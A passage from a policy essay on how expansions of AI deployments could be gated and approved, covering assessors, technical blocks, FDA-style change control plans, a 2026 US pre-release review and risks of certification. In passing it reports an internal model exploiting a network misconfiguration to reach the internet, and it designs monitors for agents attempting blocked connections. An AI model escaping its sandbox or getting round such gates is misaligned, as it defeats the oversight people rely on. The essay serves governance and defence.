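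Some critics doubt that such assessors are a real check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the people it assesses, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. The objection about authority seems right, and it makes Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners rather generous. But the lack of independent authority matters less for detection than for enforcement. METR did publish an awkward finding about Anthropic, although a company that disliked such findings could decline to renew the arrangement.

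More fundamentally, the assessors have little to compare their observations with. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of verification and auditing is premature until companies make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could confirm or refute. A scope statement for internal use would be one such claim, and might list the systems agents may change and the work a person must review. Without one, METR could report that Anthropic's agents do more in December than in August, but not whether they had gone beyond what anyone had approved.

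## Whether an expansion can be held back until it is approved

Even if METR could show that Anthropic's agents had gone beyond an approved scope, it would have no power to stop them. Stopping them requires a gate, a point at which an expansion must wait until someone with authority approves it. An alert that goes off after the accountants have started using the coding agent comes too late to serve as a gate, although it may prompt someone to stop further use until it is approved.

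### Five kinds of gate

Gates differ in what does the stopping, and this largely determines what they can hold back and who can get round them.

| Gate | Holds well | Holds poorly | Who can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical block | Tools, permissions, running time, tokens, tuning on the provider's servers | Use, and who is really at the keyboard | Administrators, anyone who finds a flaw, anyone with the weights |
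| Contract term | Visible changes by firms with a reputation to protect | Anything a customer can do unseen | Any customer willing to break the contract |
| Provider's release decision | New versions, built-in tools, wider customer groups, release of weights | Tools and scaffolds that deployers add | The provider itself, or a thief |
| Regulator's approval | Any dimension that the law covers | Changes that nobody reports | Firms that do not apply, developers abroad |
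| Professional's or insurer's refusal | Use and autonomy in one setting | Deliberate misuse | Customers who find someone more willing, or do without |

A technical block is the only one of these that works on an agent directly. It is weaker against the company that runs the agent, because the administrator who sealed the coding agent's sandbox can also open it. The block would bind the company too if someone outside the company controlled it. For example, the provider could refuse to raise the company's token limit until the company supplied proof of approval.

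A provider's release decision can also hold back expansion inside its own company. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. Lorica (2026) cites this incident in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* as a case for concrete security requirements. The weakness of such a control is that the company imposing it loses money while it is in place.

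Insurers could give a scope statement force without a new law. Aviation policies often cover only pilots with stated qualifications, and a policy for an AI system could cover only losses from uses within the system's approved scope. Lorica doubts that insurers can price risks that are hard to measure and have little history. An insurer that cannot price a risk can still refuse to cover it, but may then exclude safe uses along with dangerous ones. Insurers also have little reason to care about harm that their customers would never have to pay for.

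### When anyone can download the weights

A provider that releases a model's weights loses most of its controls at once: its filters, any review of tuning, its token limits, its identity checks and the power to withdraw the version that people already have. In June 2026, Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 for everyone because the model ran on servers that it or its partners controlled. The same order would have had very little effect on a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

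Developers of open models can still restrict use through a licence. The civil liberties group CDT (2024) describes how some release their models under "Responsible AI Licenses", which forbid certain uses. These licences can influence a company with lawyers and customers, but not an anonymous user the developer could never identify.

After a model's weights are released, controls held by other parties are more likely to remain effective than the provider's own. A bank can still refuse to connect an agent to its payment system, a pharmacist can refuse to fill a prescription, and a hosting company can close an account. These controls block only uses that need someone else's cooperation. A person who only wants advice on making a weapon doesn't need anyone's cooperation until they have to buy materials. For that kind of risk, the decision to release the weights is the last control that applies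 to everyone, and the provider cannot take the weights back afterward.

### Changes approved in advance

A gate that stopped every change would be unbearable for software. The FDA has a partial answer for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in 2022. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application, the FDA reviews the two together, and the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without applying again. The agency's guidance for AI devices asks for three parts:

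- a description of the planned modifications, specific enough for the manufacturer to test each one
- a modification protocol, which sets out the data, retraining methods, tests and pass marks, and how updates will reach users
- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

The manufacturer of software that finds tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on more images, or to make it work with another brand of scanner. If a retrained version misses its pass mark, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. Changes outside the plan, and most changes to the plan itself, fall under the ordinary rules, which may require a new application. The plan also cannot be used to change the device's intended use, for example from finding tumours to choosing treatments.

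A change control plan thus lets a product change while its use stays the same. Wegovy's liver indication was the reverse, a new use for an unchanged product. Such a plan would have suited Doctronic's service if the company wanted to replace the underlying model, but it would not have let the service start issuing first prescriptions.

The coding agent's plan might look like this, again as an invented example:

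| Planned change | Test before release | The provider may not proceed if |
|---|---|---|
| New weights from the same provider | 300 logged tasks of up to two hours each in the sealed environment, plus tests of hacking ability | The agent completes over 5 percentage points fewer tasks than the approved version, tries a blocked connection even once, or exceeds the approved level of hacking ability |
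| Routine release of the standard scaffold | The same 300 tasks | It fails the same conditions, or alters the agent's memory, number of copies or feedback |
| Budget of up to ten million tokens per task, instead of five million | The same tasks and hacking tests, at the larger budget | It fails the same conditions |

Opening the agent to accountants, connecting it to the internet or letting it approve its own changes would fall outside this plan. The larger token budget is a borderline case because it widens the scope, but only by an amount the regulator has already considered.

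The table sets a maximum level of ability as well as a minimum, because a better coding agent may also be better at hacking. A plan for tumour software would rarely need a maximum, since a better tumour detector is normally safer. The plan tests for blocked connections because a newer model, like GPT-6 Astra, may behave worse than its predecessors.

### Models updated every few weeks

Testing need not delay an update for long. The 300 tasks would take at most 600 hours of running time, or about 12 hours with 50 copies in parallel. A provider that releases an update every three weeks could run them once per update, or 17 times a year. Evidence about the engineers who review the agent's work would take longer to collect. A new version may make more convincing mistakes, and the company would need weeks of ordinary work to find out whether its engineers still caught them.

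Frequent updates cause two statistical problems. The first is that small declines can add up. If each new version only had to score within 5 points of the previous one, four updates could lower the success rate by 20 points without any version failing its test. The plan avoids this by comparing every version with the approved one.

Repeated attempts are harder to deal with because a worse version can pass by luck. Suppose the approved version completes 80% of tasks and a new one only 70%. The new version would still have about an 8% chance of passing. If the provider tried nine such versions and reran the approved version each time, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one passed. The provider should therefore have to report failed attempts, and the pass mark should become stricter as they accumulate. Even an agent that attempted no blocked connections in 300 runs might still attempt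 one in almost 1% of runs.

The main difficulty is that a change control plan can cover only changes that developers can describe beforehand. They can describe a routine update, but they often discover what a newly trained model can do only by testing it. Many new models would exceed the ceiling on hacking ability and go back to the regulator. That seems right, though it means a plan would reduce full reviews most for the models that change least.

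### Federal review before release

In the United States, the closest equivalent to a government approval requirement for frontier models is a review before release, which President Donald Trump ordered on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners, whom they choose together with the government. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence.

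The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the text. On 30 October the government replied that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from disclosure, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The index of those records lists a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement with the group in September.

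Nobody outside the process can therefore tell whether the framework covers later changes, such as new tools or a larger computing budget. The order gives little reason to expect that it does, since it refers to models "under development" and to planned releases but does not mention changes after release. Earlier agreements between Anthropic, OpenAI and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provided for access to major new models both before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such access would let testers return to a model once it had new tools, but would not by itself let them hold the tools back.

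*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the review is voluntary only in name. The argument rests mainly on the order of events in June and July. Ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 26 June OpenAI, which had planned an open launch, limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June after a review, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. On 8 July the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

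These events show that the government held back a release for 12 days. OpenAI may have agreed out of fear of similar treatment, which is a reasonable inference from the timing. The Anthropic case is more relevant to expansions, because Fable 5 was already on sale. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls. So the government can act after release, but in this case it relied on a law about foreign access. A deployer that gives an agent control of a payroll would trigger neither that law nor the review before release.

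### Proposals for a stronger gate

Calls for FDA-style approval, such as Hinton's, have reached Congress in stricter form. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest by requiring approval before release. It would give a legal basis to roughly what the administration already does. As described there, though, the approval applies to a model's release, so it is not clear that a customer's new use of an approved model would need another.

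*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) instead proposes that the government define hazard levels for AI, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Each level would require safeguards, which independent examiners would check inside the companies. This could catch an expansion if the levels took account of a model's tools and users, much as a laboratory's precautions depend on what its staff do with a pathogen. If the levels depended only on test scores, a model could gain access to a power company's controls and stay at the same level.

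Industry might also control part of the approval process. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force launched in October, may let developers set up a self-regulatory body for safety standards. Hashim and colleagues report that the task force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

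The most common objection is delay. A 30-day review is tolerable for a major release, and even Lorica, who is cautious about new regulation, accepts short delays to complete safety testing. But if every expansion needed a 30-day review, a provider that made one change a month would always be under review. Approving changes in advance would avoid much of this delay.

Cost is harder to reduce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres assess models for the government. It accepts that another assessor adds time and expense, but argues that the expense is manageable because these centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts. That may be true for a few frontier models a year, but it would not be for thousands of deployments.

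The proposal responds to a worry about concentrated power, since the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The opposite danger is capture by industry. Lorica cites the credit rating agencies, which gave top grades to shaky mortgage securities before the financial crisis while taking payment from the banks that issued them. He prefers the model of Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation with independent standards and long experience of how products fail. The research centres would also avoid the rating agencies' conflict of interest, because developers do not fund them.

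Politicians can also misuse the power to hold back an expansion. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one party's national committee early access before an election but not the other's. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but it would be hard to discover if the criteria were secret. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal to a court would reduce this risk more than moving the decision to a different agency would.

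Keeping the review framework secret also puts small developers at a competitive disadvantage, because they cannot prepare for a test whose rules they have not seen. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that have read the framework are large, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Publishing the rules would let small developers prepare, but they would still have to pay to comply, so a regulator would probably have to base its fees on the developer's size or exempt models far below the danger level.

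### Whether a certificate could do harm

All these proposals are based on the assumption that an approved scope makes people safer, but it could make them less safe. A certificate may raise trust in a product, and higher trust may lead people to rely on it more or use it outside its scope. The extra exposure may then cause more harm than the certificate prevents, though each step in this argument needs evidence.

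There is fairly good evidence that certification labels increase people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially for high-stakes decisions. Scharowski and colleagues found this in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), using 12 interviews and a survey of 302 people. Participants were responding to imagined situations, so real customers might pay less attention to a label.

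People also tend to think approval means more than it does. Schwartz and Woloshin surveyed almost 3,000 American adults for *Communicating Uncertainties About Prescription Drugs to the Public* (2011). They found that 39% wrongly believed the FDA approves only extremely effective drugs, and 25% wrongly believed it approves only drugs without serious side effects. If so many people misunderstand a familiar kind of approval, many would probably take an AI system's being "approved for repairing business software" to mean that it is safe.

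Evidence that certification makes users less careful is more indirect. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists who read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. This shows that trained people can rely too much on AI. But the experiment compared good advice with bad advice, not certified systems with uncertified ones, so it does not show that a certificate would have had this effect.

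Whether the harm from extra use outweighs the benefit of certification depends on whether that use falls within the certified scope. Suppose 100 of a million monthly sessions are harmful, and the tests and safeguards required for a certificate reduce that to 60. If the certificate attracted more use within the scope, at the same lower rate of harm, use would have to rise by 67% before the total returned to 100, and the extra sessions would also bring benefits. But if one in 2,000 sessions outside the scope were harmful, 80,000 of them, an 8% rise in use, would cancel the reduction. False reassurance is therefore mainly a problem when it leads people to use the system outside its scope, so the gates that prevent this matter more than the certificate's wording.

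Experience with other safety measures is mixed. In *The Lulling Effect* (1984), the economist Kip Viscusi argued that child-resistant caps on medicines made parents careless, and found no fall in aspirin poisonings that he could attribute to the caps. Rodgers (1996) later estimated, in *The Safety Effects of Child-Resistant Packaging for Oral Prescription Drugs*, that the packaging had cut young children's deaths from oral prescription drugs by about 45%. Some parents may well have become less careful, but the caps on prescription drugs still seem to have saved many lives.

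Edelman found in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) that websites with one popular privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it. The issuer verified little, so the seal attracted companies that needed to look better than they were. An AI certificate based only on a provider's own statements could easily attract similar applicants.

Defenders of certification can reply that people trust uncertified products too. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, even though the FDA had not cleared it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) reports that at one hospital system the tool missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. The right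 comparison is therefore between trust with a certificate and trust without one, which is already high for popular AI products.

This reply is convincing where the certificate rests on real tests. The misunderstanding of approval can also be partly corrected. Schwartz and Woloshin briefly explained to some participants that new drugs may have rare side effects that only appear later. The share who chose an older heartburn drug over an equally effective new one rose from 34% to 53%. A scope statement could include an equally plain sentence about what nobody has tested. But almost half still chose the new drug, so an explanation would supplement a technical block rather than replace it.

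### Three designs compared

Suppose the software company now wants to give its coding agent internet access, which the scope statement forbids. Three approval designs would handle the request differently.

The first grants narrow certificates that widen in stages, as Utah does for its prescribing pilots. The company might let the agent reach a single download site, have an engineer examine every connection for the first 500 tasks, and then apply for more sites. Each stage produces evidence for deciding whether to extend that use in the next. This works best where outcomes are easy to count and mistakes show up quickly. It is slow, and it does nothing about people who never apply. A harm that occurs once in 100,000 tasks would also almost certainly not appear in the first 500.

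If the model were approved at full capability, and full elicitation had already included internet access, no later request to add that access would be needed. There would then be no approval step after release to bypass. Approval would depend entirely on the original tests, which the most capable models would often fail.

Under the remaining design, the regulator approves a safety argument, and the approval lapses if one of the argument's stated assumptions fails. The argument for the coding agent might be that it cannot harm outsiders because it has no route to the internet, an engineer reads each change, and its weights are the ones that the assessors tested. Each assumption would be monitored, and its failure would have a set consequence. For example, a small program inside the sandbox could try to reach an outside address every hour. If it succeeded, the agent would lose its permission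 to run code until someone had closed the connection or the regulator had approved a new argument. Under Measure 7.2 of the EU Code, providers are also asked to state when their justification would fail, but a failure requires them to update a report and does not trigger an automatic stop.

An automatic lapse does not require a regulator to prove harm or even to notice the change in time. It can also handle frequent updates, since a new version needs no new decision if every assumption still holds. But it can miss a change that breaks an assumption nobody thought to write down. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test, for example, nobody had stated that the agents would leave outsiders alone, so no monitor would have been checking whether they did.

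Lapses would also be common. If an argument rested on ten independent assumptions, each with a 2% chance of failing in a given month, the chance of getting through a year without a lapse would be about 9%. A hospital could not accept a system that might switch off in the middle of a night shift. After a lapse, the approval should therefore narrow to a scope that has already been tested, such as drafting without the power to send or change anything.

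For the coding agent, this last design looks best, because software can check most of its assumptions. Widening the scope in stages suits prescribing, since physicians can review each decision and the state already controls who may prescribe. Neither design would work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because no provider could monitor the assumptions or enforce the stages. Such a model needs approval at full capability before release.
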